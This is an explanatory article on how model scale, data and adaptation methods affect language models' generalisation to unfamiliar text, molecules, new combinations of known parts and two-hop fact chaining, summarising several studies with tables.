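Here L_home is the loss on held-out text from the training source, and E_home is the value it would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The difference between them is the part of the loss that scale can still remove. E_new is the loss that the best possible model trained only on the home source would still have on the new source. K and κ (kappa) set the slope and curvature. The researchers call this relationship a shifted power law.

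Kaplan's constant offset is the special case in which K and κ both equal 1. The table below shows how the gap, L_new − L_home, would change for other values. The numbers are invented, with the two floors 0.5 nats apart.

| K and κ | 2 nats above home floor | 1 nat | 0.5 nats | 0.1 nats | At the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
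| 0.8 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The gap ends at 0.5 in every row because its final value depends only on the floors. K and κ determine how the gap changes before then. When κ is 1, the gap steadily shrinks if K is above 1 and grows if K is below 1. When κ differs from 1, the gap can change direction, so a trend among small models may reverse in larger ones.

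Most of the curves between datasets were close to straight lines, with κ near 1. The clearest exceptions were the curves for models trained on mostly English text and tested on code, where κ was above 1. As these models got better at English, each further improvement helped less with code. For the loss on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, κ was usually below 1, so each improvement on the training source helped more than the one before. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model fits only when it is large or has trained for a long time.

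The estimated floors suggest that even for fairly similar mixtures of text, such as the SlimPajama and SmolLM datasets, unlimited training on one would not give the best possible loss on the other. If so, the gap is a capability limit for that kind of training data. But nobody has trained a model to its floor. The formula did predict the losses of models trained with 20 times the computation of any model used to fit it, though these had only 3.3 billion parameters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say the floors are fundamentally difficult to estimate, and they suspect that poor estimates explain many of their failed predictions.

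Another formula in use implies a different ending. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) models the loss on one kind of text as

loss = ε + β · (γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂ + …)^(−α)

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of training tokens from each source, and each γ is how much a token from that source helps. If γ is 0.1 for web pages and 1 for books, ten billion tokens of web text are worth as much as one billion tokens of books for predicting books. The floor ε is the same whatever the source, so unfamiliar training text is merely inefficient, and enough of it would close the gap. The paper fits the formula while a model trains on a mixture of all the sources, however. This can't show whether a model that never trained on books would reach the same floor.

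A loss difference can also change with scale for reasons other than generalisation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared pairs of models of equal size and training length, each tested only on its own training source. No test was OOD, yet K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72, because scale reduces the loss faster on some kinds of text than on others. A better baseline for a model on unfamiliar text is therefore a similar model that was trained on that text.

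### Changing the data and changing the model

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides results for this comparison. It uses more than 6,000 checkpoints to find which training choices change the curve relating two losses. Most of its comparisons change one factor and keep the others fixed. The factors include the training data, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length and optimiser settings. The table shows some of the models after about 8 billion tokens of training. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention heads.

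| Training data | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama, 417 million | 2.90 | 3.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, 421 million | 2.90 | 4.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama, 365 million | 2.98 | 3.98 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama, 417 million | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba, 421 million | 3.32 | 2.75 |
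| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama, 365 million | 3.41 | 2.82 |

On the Pile, the larger Llama model does 1.14 nats worse if it trained on FineWeb-Edu than if it trained on the Pile, and the smaller one does 1.16 nats worse. A Llama model trained on the Pile does only 0.42 or 0.43 nats worse on FineWeb-Edu than one trained there. Among the models with about 420 million parameters, changing the architecture alters these gaps by at most 0.13 nats, while swapping the training and test sources changes them by at least 0.7. The gap therefore depends on the two sources and which one the model trained on, and training on the Pile prepares a model for FineWeb-Edu's educational web pages better than training on those pages prepares it for the Pile.

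Across the study, changing the training data shifted the curves substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved them slightly. The tokenizer and architecture usually had small effects, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the effects of model size, context length and optimiser settings negligible.

Model size can still affect the gap. The training data determines which curve a model is on, and a larger model is further along that curve because its loss is lower. If the curve's slope differs from 1, the gap changes as the loss falls.

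The evidence on size is also limited. The researchers trained models with roughly 400 million parameters, varying somewhat in depth and width, and included models from other developers. They think much larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they didn't test such models. They also note two training methods that may be exceptions. Some models that use the same vectors to read and produce tokens didn't follow the usual curve, and other researchers found that gradually increasing a model's depth during training changed how often it answered correctly at a given loss.

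### Accuracy on the line

Loss-to-loss laws extend an older finding about image classifiers. When researchers plotted many classifiers' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on a shifted set, the points fell close to a line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". This led to a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

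Suppose the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 72% for one with 90%. If making the model larger moves it from the first point to the second, the absolute gap falls from 20 points to 18, but its effective robustness is zero at both because its OOD accuracy rose exactly as much as the line predicts. A model with 80% ID and 66% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of six points. It does better on unfamiliar images than its ID accuracy predicts, which is what a method for improving generalisation should achieve.

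According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, earlier studies of models that handle both images and text found that most changes to training failed to do this, and that only more diverse data made a significant difference. A study of reading comprehension found similar trends for different types of language model after fine-tuning. Effective robustness is a stricter test of scale than the gap, since a model can narrow the gap just by moving along the line. It doesn't replace the gap, though, because a user who needs correct answers on unfamiliar inputs benefits from a higher OOD score even if the line predicted it.

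### Language models for molecules

In this kind of test, scale reduces the gap most for models that predict molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, for example in SMILES notation, so a language model can learn to predict it token by token. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, trained models of 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters on about 100 million molecules from the PubChem database.

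Each of the four held-out test sets contained 175,000 molecules. The first was a random sample, used as the in-distribution (ID) test. The second contained molecules whose core ring structures were absent from the training data, the third contained the heaviest molecules, and the fourth contained those least similar to the rest. The new ring structures raised the loss by only about 2% at every size. The tests on the heaviest and least similar molecules were much harder. The table gives the loss in bits per molecule, where one bit is about 0.69 nats.

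| Parameters | Random | Heaviest | Least similar | Heaviest ÷ random | Least similar ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 71.5 | 422 | 172 | 5.9 | 2.41 |
| 5 million | 54.1 | 243 | 92 | 4.5 | 1.70 |
| 32 million | 48.1 | 168 | 68 | 3.5 | 1.41 |
| 157 million | 46.0 | 143 | 62 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| 300 million | 45.5 | 132 | 60 | 2.9 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 45.0 | 126 | 59 | 2.8 | 1.31 |

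Both gaps shrink considerably, whether measured as a ratio or a difference. For the heaviest molecules, the loss falls from 5.9 to 2.8 times the random-sample loss, and the difference falls from about 350 bits to 81. Most of the improvement comes early. Increasing the model from 0.5 million to 32 million parameters lowers the ratio for the least similar molecules from 2.41 to 1.41, and a further thirtyfold increase lowers it only to 1.31. The ratio may be levelling off above 1, but testing that would require fitting a curve with a term for the floor.

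The final ratio of 2.8 overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the losses are totals for whole molecules and heavy molecules tend to have longer strings. If the heavy molecules' strings were twice as long, even a model that handled them as well as the lighter ones would have a ratio of about 2. Length can't explain why the ratio fell, since every model was tested on the same molecules.

The fall also cannot be credited to size alone, because the larger models were trained on more data. Balaji and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for every model, so the smallest had about 10 million tokens and the largest about 20 billion. Kaplan's finding that only the ID loss matters would make the distinction between size and data less important, but the chemistry experiment does not test that finding.

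Balaji and colleagues also trained models on three other collections and measured the gap for each collection's least similar molecules as a percentage of the loss on a random sample. With scale, the gap narrowed for PubChem and for a sample of 1.5 billion molecules from ZINC-22, but widened for MOSES and ChEMBL, which have about 1.9 million molecules each. The researchers attribute the widening to the models fitting the smaller collections more tightly.

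A larger model trained for longer on a small collection mostly learns the same molecules more thoroughly. By a rough estimate based on typical string lengths, MOSES contains about 53 million tokens and ChEMBL about 91 million. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would go through MOSES nearly 400 times and ChEMBL about 220 times. It would go through PubChem about four times and would not finish ZINC-22 once.

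But MOSES and ChEMBL also cover a narrower range of molecules. MOSES, for instance, contains only drug-like molecules made from a restricted set of atoms. Training on 1.9 million molecules chosen at random from PubChem would help show whether quantity or variety matters more. Expressing the gap as a percentage also adds some uncertainty, because a constant difference in loss becomes a larger percentage as the ID loss falls. The widening gap therefore doesn't show that larger models got worse at predicting unfamiliar molecules.

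Other choices seem at first to matter as much as scale. With 32 million parameters, the gap for the least similar PubChem molecules was 41% when each atom had its own token, but 32% with byte pair encoding. That is about the gap that the atom-level model has with a billion parameters. However, byte pair encoding also lowered the ID loss. To see whether the models had moved to a new curve, we can take each one's ID loss and read off the OOD loss that the atom-level models in the table above would have at that point:

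| Change at 32 million parameters | ID loss | OOD loss expected from the atom-level curve | Actual OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFIES notation | 50.9 | 79 | 80 |
| SAFE notation | 50.2 | 76 | 75 |
| Byte pair encoding | 46.4 | 63 | 61 |
| Encoder–decoder architecture | 47.6 | 67 | 69 |

All four are within three bits of the expected value. Most of the apparent advantage or disadvantage comes from a better or worse ID loss, as expected from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results for ordinary text. Along this curve, each one-bit reduction in loss on familiar molecules comes with a reduction of roughly two to five bits on the least similar ones, which is why the gap shrinks. In Kaplan's experiments the ratio was about one to one.

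### Unfamiliar text as a yardstick

Loss on unfamiliar text can also help developers compare models. In-distribution loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different data, because each model is tested on different text. A model trained on simple, repetitive text can have a low in-distribution loss and still answer questions badly.

In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a shared test from text outside the models' training mixtures. They had a language model extract the concepts behind questions from 16 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They then searched a large web collection for passages on each concept, used a second model to discard irrelevant ones, and had the first model rewrite the rest as explanations and worked problems. This produced 86,102 texts in six subject areas. For each area, they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the loss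 on these texts into an average benchmark score.

The curves matched the scores of open models from different families with a mean squared error of about 0.0015, or a typical error of four percentage points. In a comparison of three models with different architectures and data, the loss on the new texts tracked benchmark scores much better than the ID loss did. When the researchers switched the training data partway through a run, the relationship between ID loss and benchmark scores jumped, while the relationship between loss on the new texts and benchmark scores stayed nearly the same.

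These texts are OOD in a weaker sense than code is for a model trained on English. Sun and colleagues designed them around the benchmarks they wanted to predict, and took the source passages from the kind of web text that many models train on. The method is useful for choosing between models, but it does not show that performance on just any unfamiliar text would predict benchmark scores.

In chemistry, lower loss has not always led to better results on later tasks. As Balaji and colleagues' models grew from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, their loss on the least similar molecules fell from 92 bits to 59. The researchers then trained the models further to design molecules with desired properties, but the total score across 22 tasks rose only from 16.45 to 16.68 with model size. They suggest that the tasks need only a small model that can propose valid and varied molecules, and that the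 later training accounts for most of the performance. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) likewise found that pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but that in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on later tasks.

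## New combinations of known parts

Text from a new source can differ from the training data in topic, vocabulary and style at once. A more controlled test keeps every part of the input familiar and changes only how the parts combine. Success on such a test is called compositional generalisation. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) gives the example of someone who learns an invented adjective, "daxy", and can immediately use it in any number of sentences. The paper suggests that neural networks need so much training data partly because they lack this ability.

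Two studies from 2022 had seemingly conflicting results on whether larger models are better at handling new combinations of known parts. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers adapted the models to the task.

### Three tests and one way to split them

Much of the evidence comes from semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute. Three datasets recur:

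| Dataset | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: artificial commands | jump twice and turn left | JUMP JUMP LTURN |
| GeoQuery: geography questions written by people | What states border Texas? | answer state next_to stateid texas |
| CFQ: 239,357 computer-generated questions, many about films | Who directed Elysium? | a database query for the people who directed that film |

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

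A random split into training and test questions makes the test in-distribution (ID). Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) devised a harder split for CFQ in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. For example, if the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test could ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The parts, called atoms, are the same, but their combinations, called compounds, are new. In CFQ the atoms are the rules used to generate each question, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together.

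To compare the training and test sets, they calculate

divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, and for compounds it is 0.1. With the lower value, a compound that is ten times rarer in training than in the test still contributes 79% of the overlap it would have at equal shares, compared with 32% at α = 0.5. A compound that never occurs in training contributes nothing. The compound measure therefore depends mostly on which combinations are missing, while the atom measure also responds strongly to differences in frequency.

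A maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) split makes the compound divergence as large as possible while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. CFQ's three MCD splits have compound divergences of about 0.7. Reserving some query patterns for the test set gives a compound divergence of only 0.008, because nearly all the smaller combinations inside those patterns still occur in training. With about 100,000 training examples, a transformer trained from scratch scored over 98% on a random split and under 20% at a compound divergence of 0.7.

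### Worked examples in the prompt

Hosseini and colleagues tested in-context learning with one to ten worked examples in the prompt. On GeoQuery, the relative gap was smaller for larger models in all four families they tried (OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex). Because one half of a dataset may be harder than the other, they took examples and questions from both halves, in all four pairings. Each half supplied half of the ID questions and half of the OOD ones, so any difference in difficulty cancelled out.

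The other two datasets, CFQ and SCAN, provide much less evidence because every model outside the Codex family scored close to zero even on ID questions, leaving no meaningful gap to measure. On SCAN, the larger Codex model had a much higher OOD score than the smaller one, but its relative gap was about the same.

More examples in the prompt reduced Codex's relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but increased it on SCAN. Some of the reduction may have come from the added examples supplying missing words and symbols. On GeoQuery, a single example covered about 75% of the words and symbols needed for an out-of-distribution question and 81% of those needed for an in-distribution question. Ten examples covered all of them for both kinds of question.

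### How adaptation can reverse the answer

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting a pretrained model. Fine-tuning updates all the model's parameters. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors (100 in this study) placed before every input. In-context learning trains no parameters. The study used two families of Google models, T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and PaLM, with 8 billion to 540 billion.

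As models grew, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was generally flat or fell with fine-tuning, but rose with in-context learning. Prompt tuning also benefited more from scale than fine-tuning. The table gives GeoQuery results for the smallest and largest T5 models with fine-tuning and prompt tuning, and for the smallest and largest PaLM models with in-context learning. OOD accuracy is the average over three splits that maximise compound divergence.

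| Method and model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, T5 60M | 91.1% | 68.3% | 22.8 points | 25% |
| Fine-tuning, T5 11B | 92.9% | 67.6% | 25.3 points | 27% |
| Prompt tuning, T5 60M | 73.6% | 55.0% | 18.6 points | 25% |
| Prompt tuning, T5 11B | 93.6% | 81.2% | 12.4 points | 13% |
| In-context learning, PaLM 8B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 20.7 points | 33% |
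| In-context learning, PaLM 540B | 86.8% | 63.6% | 23.2 points | 27% |

Scale had no apparent effect on the gap when T5 was fine-tuned, but the relative gap halved with prompt tuning. The two 2022 studies agree on in-context learning, since the relative gap in PaLM also shrinks with size. The absolute gap grows slightly because in-distribution accuracy rises more than out-of-distribution accuracy.

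The sizes of these gaps are approximate. The ID models had 600 training questions and the OOD models only 440, so part of each gap may come from the OOD models having less data. Most of the gain from prompt tuning comes from the largest model. OOD accuracy was 62.3% with 3 billion parameters, slightly below the 64.8% of the next smaller model, and 81.2% with the largest.

Unlike on the other datasets, fine-tuned models improved with size on CFQ. Average accuracy on its three MCD splits rose from 27.8% to 36.7% between the smallest and largest T5 models, and from 34.0% to 53.4% between PaLM 8B and 62B. Accuracy on the random split stayed above 99%, so the gap shrank. With prompt tuning, T5's accuracy rose with model size from 0% to 38.1%, slightly above the fine-tuned model of the same size. With in-context learning, even PaLM 540B reached only 8.4%, but its prompts had room for only 12 to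 15 examples on average, whereas fine-tuning used 95,743.

The mistakes suggest why fine-tuning gained so little from size. When asked "what river flows through m0", where m0 stands for a place, the largest fine-tuned T5 model produced a query for rivers located in m0. In the training queries, the symbol for "located in" followed the one for "river" 51 times, while the symbol for "traverses" followed it only 4 times. In 72% of this model's errors on that split, the wrong sequence of symbols was more common in training than the right one. On a dataset of calendar requests, the smallest T5 model correctly looked up the user's team when asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", while the largest created an event called "Team Meeting".

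So a larger model may fit the patterns in a small training set more closely, including patterns that give wrong answers for new combinations. Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models more often failed to recombine parts, but saw no similar trend with prompt tuning, which trains few parameters, or in-context learning, which trains none. Flawed test questions can't explain much of the flat performance, because only about 15% of the errors on GeoQuery's compositional splits came from problems such as ambiguous annotations.

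The training settings could explain some of it, though. To save computation, the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings on smaller models and applied them to the larger ones. They also ran each experiment only once. Prompt tuning isn't always better, either. When the calendar training set included only 32 requests that mixed two domains, the largest T5 model scored 59.2% on such requests with fine-tuning and 23.6% with prompt tuning.

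Scores also depend on how the prompt is built. On CFQ's MCD splits, PaLM 540B scored 22.4% instead of 8.4% when researchers used the correct answer to choose the most relevant examples. This isn't possible in real use, where the answer is unknown, but it shows that poor examples were part of the problem. Later in 2022, Drozdov and colleagues set a new record on CFQ by prompting a model to break each question into parts and translate them in sequence (*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*). A low score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what the model can do.

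### More data at a fixed cost

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, varied the amount of training data while keeping the model size and the number of training steps fixed. They built much larger versions of CFQ and trained transformers on about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 examples. Because the number of steps was fixed, each example was used fewer times when there was more data.

On random splits, the error rate stopped falling at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples. On splits with high compound divergence, where the test contained new combinations, it was still falling at the largest training size. But a large gap remained. Even at a moderate divergence of 0.2, the error rate was about ten times that of the random split.

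Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the plateau on random splits comes mainly from the fixed amount of computation, and that larger models would have kept improving. Their results can't show where the error on new combinations would settle, because the experiments didn't reach that point.

Broadening the language by extending the rules that generated the questions roughly tripled the error rate at which the model levelled off, even when questions were split randomly between training and testing. New sentence structures increased errors more than new vocabulary did, although the vocabulary created far more possible questions. This suggests that putting an unfamiliar item into a familiar structure is easier for transformers than handling new ways of combining rules.

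### Scaling when the training data cover the task

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing the amount of data and the size of the model can be enough for a network to handle new combinations of known parts. Their main experiments used multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention, trained on artificial tasks, rather than language models.

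Each family of tasks has M modules, which are grids of numbers. Each task uses a weighted sum of up to K modules to define a small network that turns input numbers into output numbers. The perceptron receives the same input and a description of the task, and has to produce the network's output. The number of ways to choose K modules grows from 560 when M is 16 and K is 3 to 906,192 when M is 32 and K is 6. The researchers kept between an eighth and more than 99% of the tasks out of training, and tested the perceptron on those.

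Performance on the held-out tasks improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. With 16 modules and 3 components, R² reached at least 0.95 for each of six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed to pass 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

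They also proved that a perceptron can match any family of this kind to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons. For a given accuracy, doubling the modules from 16 to 32 at most roughly doubles this number, but it multiplies the number of possible sets of six modules by 113. Memorising every combination therefore quickly takes far more neurons than learning the general rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a compact solution, though in the experiments it often did.

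The result also depends on coverage. The training tasks must include every module, and the modules must not fall into separate groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and modules 9 to 16 likewise appear only with one another, several rules could fit every training task but give different results when the groups mix. No amount of training on the same tasks can determine which rule is right. In the experiments, breaking either condition reduced performance on new combinations. Performance also fell when a few modules appeared rarely, but not when a few appeared especially often.

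In the networks that succeeded, the researchers could identify which modules made up a task by applying a linear formula to the network's internal values. When worked examples described the task, the same method failed on the raw description (R² of −0.23) but worked on the internal values (R² of 0.90), so the network had computed the modules' identities itself. Across network sizes, the method's accuracy correlated closely with the network's performance on new combinations.

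The researchers found a similar but looser relationship in four image generators, which were more likely to draw a requested combination correctly when its parts could be read from the generator's internal values. These are correlations, so they don't show that making the parts easier to read would improve performance.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of training data's variety and quantity separately. They trained image classifiers to identify two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. For example, with four colours and four shapes, each appearing in two combinations, training covers 8 of the 16 possible pairs. Adding more images of the same pairs did not improve accuracy on the unseen pairs, but adding new pairs and new colours or shapes did. They selected each model's best checkpoint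 using the test set, which tends to inflate scores, so the lack of improvement from extra images is more convincing.

They also proved that two combinations per property value can be enough if the network represents an object as the sum of its properties. In that case

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

and the network can represent a red circle without having seen one. The sum works only if the observed pairs connect the colours and shapes to one another, much like Redhardt and colleagues' condition that the modules must mix. Ordinary training data often leave such gaps. Uselis and colleagues note that pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images.

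Some evidence suggests that transformers also benefit from size on artificial tasks. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), accuracy on compositional reasoning improved consistently as the models became larger, but models with internal vectors of 128 or 256 numbers were more likely to learn analogical reasoning than models with 64 or 512. All sizes used the same training settings, so the largest models might have done better with settings chosen for their size.

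### Results from newer language models

Recent language models do much better on CFQ than those of 2022, without being larger. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports average scores on the three MCD splits of 81.1% for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 78.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Qiu and colleagues' 2022 study, PaLM 8B scored 34.0% and PaLM 62B scored 53.4%. If the newer models also score nearly 100% on the random split, the gap is now about 20 points, compared with 66 for PaLM 8B.

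Parameter count cannot explain most of this improvement. The newer models had far more pretraining data, but the fine-tuning procedures also differed. CFQ has been public since 2019, so some of its questions may have been in the newer models' pretraining data.

Fu and Liu then compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours the better ones. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's average on CFQ to as much as 83.9%. On a SCAN split that tests longer outputs, it raised accuracy from 11.9% to 23.4%. But the advantage almost disappeared when the model got ten attempts at each question. On SCAN, at least one of the ten answers was correct for 23.8% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.4% after reinforcement learning. The model with ordinary fine-tuning could already produce most of these correct answers but often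 ranked a wrong one higher. Its errors also contained more sequences that were common in the training data, as in the older T5 models.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) varied both model size and fine-tuning data. The models were given three examples of a transformation from one grid of coloured cells to another, and had to write a short program that performs it. Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 450 programs with a single operation, plus some that combined operations to a depth of two. The table shows how often at least one of 64 attempts solved a new depth-two problem.

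| Depth-two training examples | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| 250 | 29.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

Larger models did better, but giving the smallest model 150 more examples helped more than making it eight times larger. The 4B and 32B figures each come from one training run. With 100 examples, the 8B model's results had a standard deviation of three points across runs, so the small difference between 4B and 8B in that row could be chance.

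These results also depended on examples that required combining operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally looks like two operations, but a single half-turn does the same thing. When the 100 training programs had such shortcuts, the 8B model solved less than 1% of the test problems. Even without such shortcuts, its success rate fell from 18.3% to 6.9% if the researchers didn't choose the three example grids carefully. For instance, if every grid is symmetrical, flipping it changes nothing, and a simpler program without the flip fits the examples equally well. A dataset can therefore contain many apparent combinations and still do little to teach a model to combine operations.

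Reinforcement learning did not make up for unsuitable training examples. It produced almost no correct depth-two programs when it started from a model trained only on single operations. When it started from a model trained on 100 suitable combinations, it raised the success rate by 2.1 points with 64 attempts per problem but produced no detectable gain with 512.

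## Chaining two learned facts

The tests in the previous section required models to recombine words and operations from the input. A model may also have to combine facts that it learned during training. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", for example, it needs the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Michelle, who links the two facts, the bridge. Models do better when they can write the bridge down first, but the experiments below require an immediate answer, so the model has to take both steps internally.

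An ordinary transformer can learn to chain some facts almost perfectly while failing completely on others that it recalls just as well. Making the model larger or training it longer doesn't help with these failures, but sharing parameters across its layers does, as does changing the training examples.

### Two million steps without progress

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world to control exactly what a model learned. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all arbitrary tokens. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each pointing to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. Because the links are random, a model can't guess one fact from the others.

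The researchers split the facts 95:5, into 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. The training set contained all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-hop questions with answers that chained only ID facts. The main run used 7.2 of these questions per ID fact, or about 273,600 in total, which is roughly 38% of all possible chains of ID facts.

The ID test used other chains of the same 38,000 facts. In the OOD test, both facts in each chain came from the group of 2,000. The model had therefore trained on every fact in the OOD test, but never on a chain that used any of them.

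The model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers. After about 14,000 steps it answered over 99% of the training examples correctly, but its ID accuracy had not exceeded 9.2%. It had mostly memorised the two-hop answers one by one. With further training, ID accuracy rose to almost 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as it took to fit the training data. OOD accuracy stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues continued training to 2 million steps, more than 3,000 passes through the data.

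Longer training widened the absolute gap from at most nine points at step 14,000 to nearly 100 at the end. The relative gap stayed at 100% because the model never answered an OOD question correctly.

Larger models went through the same stages in fewer steps but also failed on the OOD test. When the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding entities, while keeping the same number of two-hop examples per fact, ID accuracy rose at the same pace relative to training accuracy and OOD accuracy remained zero. The number of two-hop examples per fact had a much larger effect on speed. With 18 per fact, about 95% of all possible ID chains, ID accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data, but OOD accuracy was still zero.

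### Where the model keeps its facts

A transformer passes its internal vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer normally has its own parameters. Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out what the layers were doing. The logit lens converts an internal vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer, which gives an idea of what the vector represents. For causal tracing, they replaced a vector with the one from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

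In the trained model, a question such as "Barack, wife, born in" went through three stages:

1. The lower layers looked up the first fact. By layer 5, the vector at the position of "wife" represented Michelle.
2. The vector at the position of "born in" still represented that relation at layer 5.
3. The upper layers combined the two vectors and looked up Michelle's year of birth.

The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so the model needs a copy of the second fact there. Training on a fact by itself doesn't create that copy, because the model can answer from the lower layers alone. Only two-hop examples that use the fact as their second step train the model to store it in the upper layers. None of the 2,000 OOD facts appears in such an example. In the OOD test, the model still found the right bridge by layer 5, but the upper layers didn't contain the second fact.

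The same account explains grokking, the late generalisation on ID questions. To memorise everything, the model has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. To chain facts, it needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most 40,000 copies in the upper ones. Memorising is quicker to learn, but chaining uses less of the model's capacity. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step and so favours chaining. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as this explanation predicts. It also explains why the number of two-hop examples per fact matters more than the total amount of data, since memorising each extra example adds another answer to store.

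But economy doesn't favor copying the OOD facts into the model's upper layers, because the copies would take up capacity without improving any answer in the training set. This argument is better evidence for a limit than the flat curve alone, since the curve could still rise after 3 million steps.

Both facts in Wang and colleagues' test were from the OOD group, so we can't tell from the scores alone which step failed. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately with the same kind of data. The table also gives their results for looped models, which run the same layers twice, and for a version with real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

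| First fact used in training chains? | Second fact used in training chains? | Ordinary transformer | Looped, artificial facts | Looped, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The ordinary transformer failed whenever the second fact had never been part of a chain. An unfamiliar first fact was a much smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues then continued training only the upper layers, on single OOD facts supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially in both failing cases. This strongly supports the idea that the upper layers had lacked the facts in a usable form.

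### Comparing two facts is easier

Some questions about two facts avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare entities, such as which of two people is older. The data had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the facts (the OOD facts) never appeared in a training comparison. The model again generalised only after grokking, but this time it also succeeded with the OOD facts.

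The difference is that neither lookup depends on the other. The model looked up both ages in its lower layers, at the positions of the two names, and compared them in its upper layers. It never had to look up a fact in the upper layers, so it could use OOD facts in the same way as ID facts. The failure in chaining is therefore specific to lookups that have to happen in order, and doesn't show that transformers can't combine facts they have learned separately.

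### Letting layers share their facts

If a model can't use a fact because it is stored in the wrong layers, one remedy is to make the lower and upper layers share parameters. Wang and colleagues did this with the first four and last four layers of their model. Accuracy on OOD chains rose, though much more slowly than on ID chains. Sharing also halves the number of separate layer parameters, so a smaller model improved on OOD chains where larger ones had not.

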